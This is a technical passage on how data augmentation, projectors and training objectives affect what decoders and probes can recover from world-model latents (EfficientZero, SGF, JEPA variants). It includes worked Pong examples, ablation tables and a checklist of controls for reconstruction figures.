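Colour distortion removed hue and crops removed position, as the theory suggests. But adding colour distortion to the crops restored most of the position information. With crops alone, the encoder could match two views of an image by their background hue without encoding much else. Colour distortion made that shortcut useless. A property may therefore be missing because the encoder had an easier way to lower its loss, rather than because the augmentation removed it.

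It is an open question whether the proof extends to SimSiam, the method behind EfficientZero's consistency loss. Von Kügelgen and colleagues found mostly the same pattern in experiments with Barlow Twins, the loss that R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer use.

### How a projector can spare the latent

Many of these methods apply the matching loss to the output of a *projector*, a small network that takes the latent as input. Suppose a latent contains the ball's distance $x$ from the left edge of the court and the offset $\delta$ by which the augmentation shifted the frame. If the projector outputs only $x$, then $\delta$ adds nothing to the loss, but a decoder can still recover $\delta$ from the latent.

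*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) demonstrates this possibility with image classifiers. The researchers extended a classifier's features with numbers that carried information about how an image had been transformed, and made the final layer ignore those numbers. The classifier's outputs and loss stayed exactly the same, but the transformation became much easier to decode from the features. A loss on the outputs therefore does not determine what information an earlier layer contains.

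In trained networks, the projector does seem to protect the layer below it. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) compared encoders trained with and without one. Without a projector, the encoder used fewer of its available directions. The singular values of the latents' covariance matrix, which measure how much the latents vary in each direction, dropped much more sharply.

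EfficientZero and SGF both use the vector before the projector as their latent, so their matching losses don't force the latent to keep or drop the offset. Training one decoder on the latent and another on the projector's output can show where the offset disappears.

### One bright pixel and 81 offsets

*Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning* (Stooke, Lee and colleagues, 2021) uses a typical random shift. It moves the image by up to 4 pixels horizontally and vertically and fills the gap by repeating the edge pixels. Each axis allows nine whole-pixel shifts, from −4 to 4, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 possible offsets.

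Suppose the original frame contains one bright pixel on a dark court, and the latent determines that frame completely but has lost the offset. If the decoder's target is the shifted frame, 81 equally likely targets are compatible with the latent. The best squared-error decoder draws their average, so the bright pixel becomes a 9 by 9 square in which each pixel has 1/81 of full brightness. That is about 3 of 255 brightness steps, which is practically black. The expected squared error is

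$$81 \times \frac{1}{81} \times \frac{80}{81} = \frac{80}{81}$$

A black picture would have an error of 1, so drawing the smear barely reduces the error. For the 2 by 2 ball, the smear covers 10 by 10 pixels and reaches at most 4/81, or 5%, of full brightness. Smearing affects large objects less. A white 20 by 20 pixel square keeps a fully bright core of 12 by 12 pixels, with soft edges around it.

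If the target is instead the unshifted frame, a decoder can reconstruct it from the same latent with zero error. That sharp picture is not evidence that the latent contains the offset, because reconstructing the unshifted frame doesn't require it.

The latent can lose some augmentations without blurring the decoded picture, even when the target is augmented. Suppose the augmentation multiplies all pixels by a random factor that averages 1, and the latent doesn't retain that factor. The average of the possible targets is then the original frame, so the best decoder draws a sharp picture at normal brightness.

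The table shows how the choice of frames affects an ideal decoder.

| Frame the encoder receives | Decoder's target | If the latent has lost the offset | If the latent contains the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Sharp | Sharp |
| Shifted | Original | Sharp | Sharp, because the decoder learns to undo the shift |
| Shifted | The same shifted frame | Smeared | Sharp, in the shifted position |
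| Original | A separately shifted frame | Smeared | Smeared |

A probe can test whether the latent encodes a frame's offset only if the decoder has to reproduce the same shifted frame that the encoder receives. Decoding shifted frames into the originals can be a useful way to get more training data, but it hides how strongly the encoder responds to shifts. Shifting the target independently of the input produces blur whatever the latent contains. This can happen by accident if a program loads augmented frames separately for the encoder and the decoder.

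Augmentation can also cause position errors in frames decoded from rollouts. If a model's latents contain the offset and its predictor is trained with a squared-error loss on independently shifted frames, the best prediction is the average of the next frame's latents over all 81 offsets. A rollout that starts from a shifted frame may therefore show the court back in its usual position after one step. The decoded picture would then be off by up to 4 pixels in each direction relative to the shifted frame, even though the ball is in the right place on the court. SGF avoids this problem because Robine and colleagues train the predictor for its rollouts on unaugmented frames.

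### Why positions relative to landmarks survive

A shift moves the ball, the bats, the scoreboard and the edges of the court together, so the ball's distance from an edge stays the same. A latent that is identical for all 81 versions of a frame can still contain that distance, and a decoder trained on original frames can use it to draw the ball in the right place. This works because the edges and the scoreboard are fixed in the original frames. The ball's distance from a bat does not give its height on the court, because the bat also moves up and down.

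On a black screen containing only a ball, nothing else marks the ball's position. A frame with the ball at column 20, shifted right by 4 pixels, is identical to a frame with the ball at column 28, shifted left by 4. A latent that ignores shifts must therefore be the same for both original frames. The same is true of columns 28 and 36, and so on across the screen, so complete invariance would remove the ball's position from the latent. In practice, a loss term against collapse would counteract this, and the latent might keep a rough position. The ball-only screen would still be a misleading test of a model trained with random shifts, although it makes scores easy to calculate.

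Motion can also survive augmentation if every frame in a stack receives the same shift, because the ball still moves by the same number of pixels from one frame to the next. If each frame were shifted separately, the encoder would have to compare the ball with the court in every frame to work out the ball's speed.

### Two ablations that seem to disagree

Ye et al. and Robine et al. each retrained their own program on Atari games without augmentation and got very different results. The table gives scores for six of the games. A dash means the game was not part of that test.

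| Game | EfficientZero | EfficientZero without augmentation | SGF | SGF without augmentation | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 388.8 | 365.2 | 50.7 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Pong | 19.8 | 13.9 | 12.6 | −20.6 | −20.7 |
| Asterix | 6,218.8 | 13,884.0 | – | – | 210.0 |
| Up N Down | 10,238.1 | 16,380.0 | – | – | 533.4 |
| Boxing | – | – | 83.4 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Kung Fu Master | – | – | 20,169.8 | 6,031.4 | 258.5 |

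Without augmentation, EfficientZero's score fell in six of eight games, by between 6% in Breakout and 36% in Gopher, and rose in the other two. Removing the consistency loss lowered scores far more, so Ye and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from this loss and not from augmentation. The two rises may be chance, because scores can vary widely between runs. In the main experiment, three runs of the full program scored between 15,031 and 43,220 on Asterix and between 8,096 and 22,718 on Up N Down, according to the paper's supplement. Pong scores varied only from 18.8 to 21.0, so the fall to 13.9 is more likely to be a real, moderate effect.

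SGF did worse in all five games tested. In Boxing and Pong it was hardly better than random play. The smallest drop in score was 38%, in Ms. Pacman.

EfficientZero and SGF use augmentation differently. Ye and colleagues describe EfficientZero's augmentation as part of the consistency component, and its encoder also learns from predicting the reward, value and policy. SGF's encoder has fewer other signals. It learns from the matching loss, from terms that keep the latents varied, and from predicting the reward and the end of the game. SGF also augments the frames used for the reward and end-of-game predictions.

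Frame stacking may also matter. Both programs give the encoder four successive frames, so the inputs for two neighbouring steps share three frames. Without augmentation, SGF's encoder could match the two inputs largely by details of these identical frames, and independent shifts make that harder. EfficientZero's loss compares predictions up to five steps ahead, and from the fourth step on the two inputs share no frames. This could explain why EfficientZero needs augmentation less, but neither paper tests it.

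Finally, SGF trains its policy entirely inside rollouts, where the policy can learn to exploit the model's errors. Other world models make their predictions random to prevent this, and Robine and colleagues chose augmentation as a simpler substitute. EfficientZero runs a new search from the real frame before each move, so it probably depends less on this protection.

These scores don't measure what a decoder could recover. Without augmentation, SGF's latents might still contain the ball, the bats and the score, while the policy fails because the predictor makes errors. With augmentation, EfficientZero's latents might lose the offset without lowering the agent's score, because no reward depends on it.

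The decoded frames in the EfficientZero paper don't establish whether augmentation changes what can be decoded, because they compare models with and without the consistency loss. If augmentation entered EfficientZero only through that loss, removing the loss also removed the augmentation, and either change could have contributed to the difference between the frames. Both papers also ablate augmentation, but they report only scores for those ablations.

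### What decoders and probes have found

The most direct evidence comes from still images. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* tested whether encoders trained on augmented views ignore the augmentations. The researchers trained separate diffusion decoders on the encoders' 2,048-dimensional latents and on the outputs of their projectors. They then shifted, zoomed or recoloured a test image, encoded it, and checked whether the decoded samples changed accordingly.

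Samples from the latents preserved the object's scale, the background colours and whether the image was in colour or grey, although training had rewarded the networks for ignoring such differences. Samples from the projectors' outputs varied much more. They sometimes reflected scale, but usually not the background colours or whether the image was grey. This is expected if the latent keeps what the augmentation varies and the projector removes most of it.

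The researchers also re-encoded the decoder's samples and looked for the real image with the closest latent. For DINO, this was almost always the original. The samples were therefore plausible pictures that the encoder represented in nearly the same way as the original.

Vertical shifts were the exception, since the samples from the latents did not seem to follow them. Augmentation may have little to do with this, because these latents are averages over all positions in the encoder's last grid of features, and averaging alone removes much of the information about position. EfficientZero's latent keeps a 6 by 6 grid, whose cells each cover 16 by 16 pixels of the frame. A shift of 4 pixels is a quarter of a cell, so it could still change the values in the grid. The result for still images therefore does not show that EfficientZero's latent loses the offset.

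In the same study, a decoder trained on photographs badly reconstructed street maps in which each colour marks a type of object. A new decoder trained on such maps reconstructed them almost perfectly from the same encoder's latents, although the encoder had been trained only on photographs. Someone who shifts frames to test a latent should therefore include shifted frames in the decoder's training set. Otherwise, a bad reconstruction may only mean that the decoder has not learned to draw shifted frames.

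A classifier's features can also reflect an augmentation that doesn't affect its answers. Yan and Huang (2021), in *Do CNNs Encode Data Augmentations?*, made two altered versions of a photograph and trained a linear model to predict, for example, which was more zoomed in or had stronger contrast. The model used only the features of a frozen image classifier, averaged over positions. With features from ResNet-18, the linear model was right for 90% of pairs on zooming in, 81% on aspect ratio, 72% on hue and 100% on contrast, where guessing would give 50%.

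The information became harder to read in later layers. The linear model was right about zoom in 92% of pairs when it used only the first block of layers, and in 83% when it used only the last block. For hue, its accuracy fell from 78% to 66%. Yan and Huang suggest that the network gradually cancels out such differences, but they note that a more powerful model might still recover them from the late layers. They didn't test shifts. The late-layer results are more relevant to world models, whose latents usually come from the end of the encoder.

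A classifier that stays accurate on altered images is weaker evidence that the features have lost information about the alteration. *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance* (2025) describes DINO as already close to invariant to crops and moderate geometric changes, which were central to its training. On arbitrarily rotated images, a classifier using DINO's features fell to 71% accuracy, and a small network trained to make the features invariant raised this to 95%. But decoders could still recover an object's scale from DINO's latent. This can be consistent with the near-invariance, because a latent can change with scale in directions that the classifier doesn't use.

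In reinforcement learning, Stooke and colleagues trained encoders to recognise which of several hundred frames came shortly after a given one from the same recording. Most encoders were right more than 90% of the time. Stooke and colleagues report anecdotally that randomly shifting the images often lowered this accuracy while improving the performance of agents that used the encoder. Without shifts, an encoder might recognise the right frame by details at exact pixel positions, which are of little use for control. But the accuracy could also have dropped because the shifts made the task harder, so we can't tell from it what the latents had lost.

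In maps of feature activity for Breakout, an encoder trained without shifts responded mostly to the paddle, while one trained with shifts responded to the area near the ball. The second encoder was also trained on sequences of neighbouring frames, so the shifts may not be the reason for the difference. Strong activity near an object also doesn't show that its position can be decoded from the latent.

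Another of their experiments is better evidence that the offset survives. They trained encoders with random shifts, froze them, and then trained agents to control simulated robots from the latents. The agents still learned best with shifted frames. If the latents had been the same for every shift, shifting the frames could not have affected the agents. The latents must therefore have retained some response to shifts, even though training had rewarded the encoder for matching shifted views. As with a projector, the training loss acted on a smaller vector computed from the encoder's grid of features, not directly on the grid.

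### Comparing models trained with and without augmentation

No published study seems to have compared decoded frames from world models that differ only in whether they were trained with augmentation, though a method for doing so exists. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) used reconstructions from frozen features to compare SigLIP and SigLIP2, two image encoders trained on different sets of tasks. The paper also found that applying a fixed rotation to the features had nearly the same effect on the reconstruction as swapping red and blue in the input image. A latent can therefore encode a colour change in a regular way, which is easy to miss when testing only whether the latent stays the same.

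For world models, a researcher could train four versions of EfficientZero: one with both augmentation and the consistency loss, one with only augmentation, one with only the consistency loss, and one with neither. This would separate the two possible causes of the difference in its decoded frames. All four should learn from the same recordings, because if each collected its own, a better player would reach other parts of the game and its decoder would train on different frames. Several training runs of each version would show how much the results vary by chance.

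After freezing the models, the researcher would encode all 81 shifted versions of each held-out frame. A simple measure of how strongly the latent responds to the offset $\delta$ is

$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}_o \sum_i \mathrm{Var}_\delta(z_i)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Var}_{o,\delta}(z_i)}$$

This measure divides the latent's variance across shifts of one frame, averaged over frames, by its total variance across all frames and shifts. A value of zero means that shifts don't affect the latent. If the value is small but positive, a probe may still recover the offset, because it can amplify a weak but regular signal. A probe for the offset should therefore accompany this measure.

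Each model then needs two new decoders, one trained to reconstruct the original frames from their latents and the other to reconstruct the shifted frames from theirs. Suppose the model trained without augmentation gives a sharp ball in both sets of frames, while the model trained with it gives a sharp ball in the original frames but a smear in the shifted ones. Augmentation has then probably removed the offset and kept the ball's position on the court. If the augmented model's ball is also missing from the original frames, more than the offset is gone or hard to decode. Probes for the offset and for the ball's distance from the edges would help rule out a weak decoder.

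In a rollout that starts from a shifted frame, the researcher can compare each decoded picture with all 81 shifted versions of the true later frame. The best match shows where the court is in the decoded picture, and the remaining error shows what is wrong within the court. One version will match well if the court has only returned to its usual position, but none will match exactly if the ball is in the wrong place relative to the court.

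## Controls that show whether a reconstruction comes from the latent

A decoded Pong frame can match the true frame even if the latent contains very little information. The decoder's weights can store whatever is the same in every frame, such as the court, and the decoder can predict the position of one object from that of another. Researchers test how much of a decoded frame depends on the latent by comparing it with frames produced without that latent or with a worse latent.

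### A bat that follows the ball

Suppose a program always keeps the left bat level with the ball, and the latent contains the ball's position but nothing about the bat. The decoder learns that the two are always level and draws the bat in the right place. Testing on held-out episodes doesn't expose this, because the same program moves the bat there too. Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *MotionJEPA* that a state probe can also rely on this kind of correlation.

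A probe could estimate the bat's height from a latent that contains only the ball, even if the bat doesn't follow the ball perfectly. If their heights have a correlation of $\rho$, a linear estimate of the bat's height from the ball's explains a share $\rho^2$ of the variance. With a correlation of 0.95, that share is about 90%.

Researchers can test whether the latent contains the bat's position by making frames in which the ball and the bat have independent positions, then training and testing a new decoder on them. A decoder trained only on ordinary games may draw the bat from the ball's position even if the latent contains both, because either one gave the right picture during training. If the new decoder draws the bat correctly, the latent contains the bat's own position. If it draws a smear, the earlier pictures probably relied on the ball, though some of the failure may occur because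 the frozen encoder has never received such frames.

### Five controls

| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average frame | Scores the mean training frame as if it were the decoded picture | The decoder has only stored what all frames share |
| Shuffled latents | Gives the trained decoder the latent of a different frame | The picture hardly depends on the latent |
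| Untrained encoder | Trains a new decoder on latents from an encoder with random weights | Training the encoder added nothing |
| Last observed frame | Uses it as the prediction for every later step | Little changes during the rollout |
| Independent features | Trains and tests a decoder on scenes where objects vary separately | The decoder infers one object from another |

For an ideal squared-error decoder, simple formulas relate the scores of the first two controls. Let $V$ be the variance of the true frames, summed over pixels, and $G$ the variance of the decoded pictures. The expected squared errors are then

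$$\text{correct latent: } V - G, \qquad \text{average frame: } V, \qquad \text{shuffled latent: } V + G$$

If a latent completely determines the position of the 2 by 2 ball and nothing else varies, $V$ and $G$ are both about 4. The error is then 0 with the correct latent, 4 with the average frame and 8 with a shuffled latent. The shuffled latent does worse than the average frame because it makes the decoder draw a ball in the wrong place. Comparing the decoder only with shuffled latents therefore gives an improvement of 8, twice the improvement over the average frame.

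Shuffling can also test a single object. To test the bat, a researcher can swap latents only between frames where the ball is in the same place but the bat is in different places. If the error around the bat stays the same, the decoder draws the bat without using any separate information about it. Swapping latents within an episode tests the moving objects while keeping the background the same.

One drawback of using a copy of the last observed frame as a baseline is that the copy is sharp, while the decoded rollout may be blurred for reasons unrelated to the prediction. Using the decoded starting latent as the baseline at every step avoids this, because both sets of frames then come from the same decoder. If the rollout is no closer to the true frames than this baseline is, the decoded frames give no evidence that the predictor has forecast any change.

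*H-JEPA* makes a similar comparison without decoding. For a model trained on real-robot videos, the predictor's one-step error was 0.51 times the error from leaving the latent unchanged. The researchers also replaced the actions in a rollout with those from another episode. In 15 training runs whose latents had come to represent mostly the scene, this changed the predicted latents by less than 5%, so the predictions barely depended on the robot's actions. The change was 28% in a healthy model.

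### Control tasks

A powerful probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for ELMo, a language model that turns each word in a sentence into a vector. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from its vector. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave each word the same random tag wherever it appeared. These tags have no linguistic pattern, so a probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag.

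They call the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*. The table shows percentages for a linear probe and for probes with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes predict the real tags about equally well, but the largest could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising. Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that received the same word vectors. A linear probe had a selectivity of 31.4 on the trained layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, so it probably relied less on recognising individual words when it used the trained layer. Accuracy alone would suggest that training added almost nothing, because the probe reached 96.6% on the trained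 layer and 96.3% on the untrained network.

An image decoder can memorise in the same way. Suppose a game has 100 levels, each with its own background. The latent needs only 6.6 bits to identify the level, and the decoder's weights can supply the background. Testing on held-out episodes won't reveal this if they use the same levels. A control task would assign each level an unrelated photograph and train a second decoder, of the same design, to draw that photograph from the latent. If the second decoder reproduces the photographs as well as the first reproduces the backgrounds, the backgrounds may also come from memory. Testing the first decoder on levels it wasn't trained on would show whether the latent contains information about how the background looks or only which level it belongs to.

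*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines but objects that the random control task is too unlike language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so a probe that only memorises does best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone. Its own probe reached 74.48% on them, although other tests in the paper suggested that this probe was highly selective. Random tags are easier to learn from a representation that identifies words clearly. Similarly, the second decoder can draw the right photograph only if the latent identifies the level.

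*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. One random assignment may not be enough, though. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that two kinds of random control differed more in the spread of their scores than in their averages. This is a reason to repeat the shuffling several times when testing a decoder and to report the range of scores.

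### MotionJEPA's three games

Karmann and colleagues built three synthetic games to test which features a JEPA keeps. In their Pong, the agent controls both bats. In Dino, a dinosaur jumps over cacti beneath moving clouds, with hearts showing its remaining lives. In Golf, a ball has to avoid moving bars and a rotating cross on a wooden background. They chose the starting states and actions independently at random so that a probe could not easily infer one feature from another. Each scene has at most eight varying quantities, not counting speeds, so a latent of 192 numbers has ample room to encode them.

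They trained each model on 10 million episodes of four frames, froze it, and trained large non-linear probes on a million new episodes. Another 10,000 episodes supplied the test scores. They report the squared error divided by the variance of the true values:

$$\mathrm{NMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,(\hat{y} - y)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. The table gives the Pong results, averaged over three training runs, first for encoded latents and then for latents from five-step rollouts.

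| Model | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained encoder and predictor | 0.143 / 0.721 | 0.093 / 0.478 | 0.115 / 0.507 |
| LeWorldModel, default | 0.999 / 1.002 | 1.002 / 1.002 | 0.003 / 0.002 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned | 0.163 / 0.471 | 0.018 / 0.020 | 0.012 / 0.009 |
| SMWM | 1.001 / 1.001 | 0.002 / 0.002 | 1.002 / 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 / 0.122 | 0.003 / 0.004 | 0.004 / 0.005 |

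If the ball is equally likely to be anywhere across the 112-pixel frame, its position has a standard deviation of about 32 pixels. The typical error on encoded latents is then about 12 pixels for the untrained encoder, 32 for the default LeWorldModel, 13 for the tuned one and 2 for MotionJEPA.

SMWM prevents collapse by predicting the action from two successive latents, and its latents kept only the bats, which the actions control. MotionJEPA adds a second encoder for the difference between two successive frames. A small network predicts this encoder's output from the latents of the two frames, so those latents need to contain whatever changed. MotionJEPA also keeps the LeWorldModel loss term that spreads the latents into a Gaussian distribution, but with a different weight.

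Tuning LeWorldModel meant trying ten weights for that Gaussian term and choosing the one with the lowest probe error on rollouts. The best weight for Pong was 100, while the default was 0.09. Since 100 was the largest weight tried, a larger one might have done better. Tuning helped much less in the other games. In Dino, the error for the cactus was still 0.990, and in Golf the errors for the bars and the cross were about 1. MotionJEPA used the same settings in all three games, and its highest error for any feature in encoded latents was 0.095.

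LeWorldModel's decoded Pong frames kept the score and the bats but not the ball, according to their caption. This doesn't fit the default model, whose error for the bats was 1.002. It fits the tuned model better, whose errors were 0.018 for the bats and 0.163 for the ball, but the caption doesn't identify the version. If the frames came from the tuned model, the probe could still roughly locate the ball, so its absence from the picture would overstate how much information about it was lost.

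Karmann and colleagues also decoded frames from four control tasks after adding a wood texture that stayed fixed within each episode but changed between episodes. LeWorldModel's pictures mostly showed the static scene, and in Two-Room and the cube task they largely lost the moving objects. MotionJEPA's pictures showed these objects more clearly and smoothed out the fine wood grain. The probes also estimated most quantities better from MotionJEPA's latents. On Push-T, for example, the average error in the agent's position was 8.60 in the task's own units, compared with 121.17 for LeWorldModel. But the non-linear probe estimated the rotation of the gripper and the cube somewhat better from LeWorldModel's latents.

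### When an untrained encoder beats a trained one

Random weights mix the pixels without any training pressure to discard the ball, and a large probe can undo part of the mixing. The default LeWorldModel also started from random weights, but after training, the same kind of probe could no longer find the ball in its latents. This is unlikely to be because the latent was too small or the probe too weak, since the untrained encoder had the same latent size and probe design. Training must have removed the ball's position or made it much harder to extract.

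Karmann and colleagues observed such a loss during training in Dino. The probe's error for the dinosaur fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 steps, then rose to 1.0 by 20,000 steps and did not fall again. This change was not visible in the training loss.

An error near 1 doesn't prove that every trace of the ball is gone. Training and the probes both used the bfloat16 number format, which keeps only two to three significant digits, so rounding could hide a very faint signal. A signal that weak would be of little use for most practical purposes.

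On encoded latents, the tuned LeWorldModel's error of 0.163 was slightly worse than the untrained encoder's. Without the untrained encoder as a control, someone might see a recognisable ball in a decoded frame and credit the training for it. The untrained encoder's lower error doesn't make it a better world model, because the untrained predictor lost most of the ball's position within the five-step rollouts, where the error was 0.721, compared with 0.471 for the tuned model.

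### Why latent prediction favours slow features

Sobal and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, showed how a JEPA can reach zero loss while ignoring everything that moves. Their videos show a dot moving over a noisy background that stays the same throughout a video but differs between videos. Suppose the encoder copies some of the background noise $n$ into the latent and the predictor returns its input unchanged. Then

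$$z_t = z_{t+1} = n, \qquad \lVert \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t) - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 = \lVert n - n \rVert^2 = 0$$

The loss terms that penalize collapse don't prevent this, because the latents still vary between videos. The whole loss is zero even though the latents contain nothing about the dot.

In experiments, the JEPAs failed to locate the dot when the noise was fixed but located it well when the noise changed every frame. Changing noise can't be predicted, so encoding it would raise the loss. A model trained to reconstruct pixels located the dot in both cases, unless the noise was much brighter than the dot.

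In another test, each video contained a stationary dot, a dot moved by known actions and a dot that moved at random. The table gives the position error for two of these dots as a fraction of the frame's width.

| Model | Stationary dot | Dot moved by actions |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA with a variance and covariance loss | 0.066 | 0.277 |
| Pixel reconstruction | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Untrained encoder and predictor | 0.265 | 0.235 |
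| Always guessing the centre | 0.289 | 0.304 |

Here too, the untrained model beat the trained JEPA on a moving object. *H-JEPA* reports 0.235 as the chance error, but that is the untrained model's error. Guessing the centre gives an error of 0.304, so the trained JEPA may have kept a little information about the moving dot.

Slow features are almost as easy to predict as static ones. If a feature has variance 1 and a correlation of $r$ between successive frames, the best linear forecast from its current value has a mean squared error of $1 - r^2$. This error is 0.02 for $r = 0.99$ and 0.75 for $r = 0.5$. A fast ball can also be predictable if the model receives enough frames to infer its speed, as LeWorldModel does. In a deterministic game, the loss therefore doesn't require the model to leave the ball out of the latent. Training may still favour the score because it is easier to learn to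 predict.

*H-JEPA* extends this argument by proving that, if backgrounds vary enough between episodes, no loss term based only on the overall distribution of single latents can rule out a latent that contains just the background. In its models, differences between episodes made up 75% of the latents' variance on DROID, a collection of real-robot videos with changing scenes, but 28% on the cube task, where the scene hardly changes. A robot missing from a decoded frame may barely raise the pixel error, as with the Pong ball.

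Judging each feature by its own speed is too simple, according to Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*. They argue that a JEPA favours the set of features $S$ whose current values tell most about the same set's next values, among the sets that fit in the latent:

$$\max_S \; I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

where $Y_t(S)$ stands for the values of these features at time $t$. A traffic light that changes at random is hard to predict, but its colour helps predict whether a cyclist will stop. To test this, they trained JEPAs with latents of only three numbers on videos of two images and a random two-valued light. The light became easier to decode the more it determined which image would change next.

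Games with independent features make the probe's score easier to interpret, but they may also change what the encoder learns. In ordinary Pong, the ball's position helps predict where the opponent's bat will go, so training gives a JEPA an additional incentive to encode the ball. A model that doesn't encode the ball in Karmann and colleagues' version might therefore do so in a game where the bat follows it. A researcher interested in ordinary Pong should train the model on ordinary games and use independent positions only for the decoder or probe.

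### What each level of H-JEPA keeps

*H-JEPA* stacks several JEPAs, and each level predicts twice as far ahead as the one below. The researchers froze four-level models and trained a separate probe and decoder for each level. In one environment, an agent dot moves through four rooms while a distractor dot moves smoothly but sometimes jumps to a random place. In another, a four-legged robot walks through a maze.

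The agent's position stayed easy to recover at every level, but the distractor's position and the state of the robot's body became harder to recover at higher levels. The decoded frames, shown for the first three levels, match these results. The distractor fades while the agent stays visible, and the robot's legs become less distinct while its place in the maze remains clear. A decoder of this design can draw the distractor, since it is visible at the first level.

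The levels didn't separate features in this way on Push-T or the cube task. There, the fastest features changed only 1.2 to 1.6 times as quickly as the slowest, compared with at least 3.1 times in the environments where the separation appeared. With so few environments, this correlation doesn't prove that the difference in speed causes the separation.

The maze has the same layout in every episode, so the decoder can memorize the walls and draw them without using the latent. In the four-room environment, each door is open or closed at random, so a correctly drawn door in a held-out episode is much better evidence that the reconstruction comes from the latent. The walking robot's latent also receives joint measurements, so clearly drawn legs don't show that the image encoder extracted their pose.

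For DROID, the researchers decoded the plans for all 16 evaluation clips and ordered them from best to worst, so readers can see the failures too. They attribute the increasing blur to the decoder. Decoding latents encoded from the recorded frames would test that explanation.

### A checklist for a published reconstruction figure

- Check that the model was frozen, or a stop-gradient protected it, while the decoder trained, and that the frames come from held-out episodes.
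- Find out what else the decoder or model received, such as a past frame or joint measurements.
- Disregard anything that looks the same in every frame, and compare the error with that of the average frame.
- For each object, consider whether another object gives away its position. Look for examples in which the two vary independently.
- For a rollout, look for the same later frames decoded from encoded latents, and for the starting latent decoded at every step.
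- Look for an untrained encoder with its own decoder, and for the effect of shuffling the latents.
- Check whether the competing models use default or tuned settings, and whether the picture and the table show the same version.
- Look for an error or detection rate for each important object, over many frames and several training runs.
- Check how the authors chose the frames.

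## What decoding cannot show about the content a model uses

Even a reconstruction that passes all of these checks doesn't show whether the model uses what the decoder draws. Suppose a decoder draws the Pong score correctly from MuZero's latents in held-out games. The score doesn't affect how the ball moves, so MuZero might predict the same rewards and choose the same moves if someone erased the score from its latents.

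### From a decoded ball to a used one

The step from "the decoder draws the ball in the right place" to "the model represents the ball's position and uses it" depends on five premises:

1. The decoder draws the ball in the right place consistently, not only in a few chosen frames.
2. The position comes from the latent, and the decoder doesn't infer it from another object.
3. The model's training is responsible for it. As the synthetic Pong game showed, a probe can sometimes locate the ball even from an untrained encoder's latents.
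4. The model's own parts, such as its predictor or value network, can extract the position from the latent.
5. Those parts do extract it, so a different position would lead to different predictions or actions.

Detection counts, shuffled latents, independent features and an untrained encoder test the first three premises. These methods can't test the last two because they only measure what a decoder or probe does with the latent.

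A decoded frame with no ball also does not by itself show that the model lacks the ball's position. The decoder may fail to draw the ball even when the latent contains its position, because the decoder is too small, the ball hardly affects its loss, or the latent has a format the decoder was not trained on. The information may also be outside the vector the researcher decoded. A single LeWorldModel latent, for example, may lack the ball's speed. Finally, the model may get the information from another source. MuZero encodes a new frame before every move, so it can react to the ball's actual position even if its predicted latents no longer contain it.

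### Present, extractable and used

The statement "the latent contains the ball's position" can mean that the latent determines the position in principle, that a certain kind of decoder can extract it, or that the model uses it.

In principle, a latent contains nearly all the information in its input. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* proves this for BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Likewise, an encoder that gives every Pong frame a different latent loses no information, however scrambled the latents look. Two different frames will rarely produce exactly the same 192 continuous numbers, so this sense of "contains"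 hardly distinguishes one model from another.

For information that a decoder can extract, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced *V-information*, or usable information. The researcher first chooses a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted decoders. Each decoder $f$ receives a latent $x$ and outputs probabilities for the feature $y$. The uncertainty that remains with the best decoder in the family is

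$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big]$$

and the usable information is the reduction in uncertainty compared with receiving no latent at all, written $\varnothing$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

If the family includes every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family it can be much less.

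Suppose an encoder records only whether the right bat and the ball are in the upper or lower half of the screen, and all four combinations are equally likely. It writes the bat's half as $b = 1$ or $-1$, the ball's half as $y = 1$ or $-1$, and stores the latent $(b, by)$:

| Bat | Ball | Latent |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | Upper | (1, 1) |
| Upper | Lower | (1, −1) |
| Lower | Upper | (−1, −1) |
| Lower | Lower | (−1, 1) |

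This code is reversible, because multiplying the two numbers gives $y$. But each number is 1 equally often for a high ball and a low one, and no weighted sum of the two does better than guessing. The latent therefore holds one bit about the ball that a decoder can recover by multiplying, but that a linear decoder can't use at all. A linear pixel decoder would draw a half-bright ball in each half of the screen, just as it would if the encoder had discarded the ball's position.

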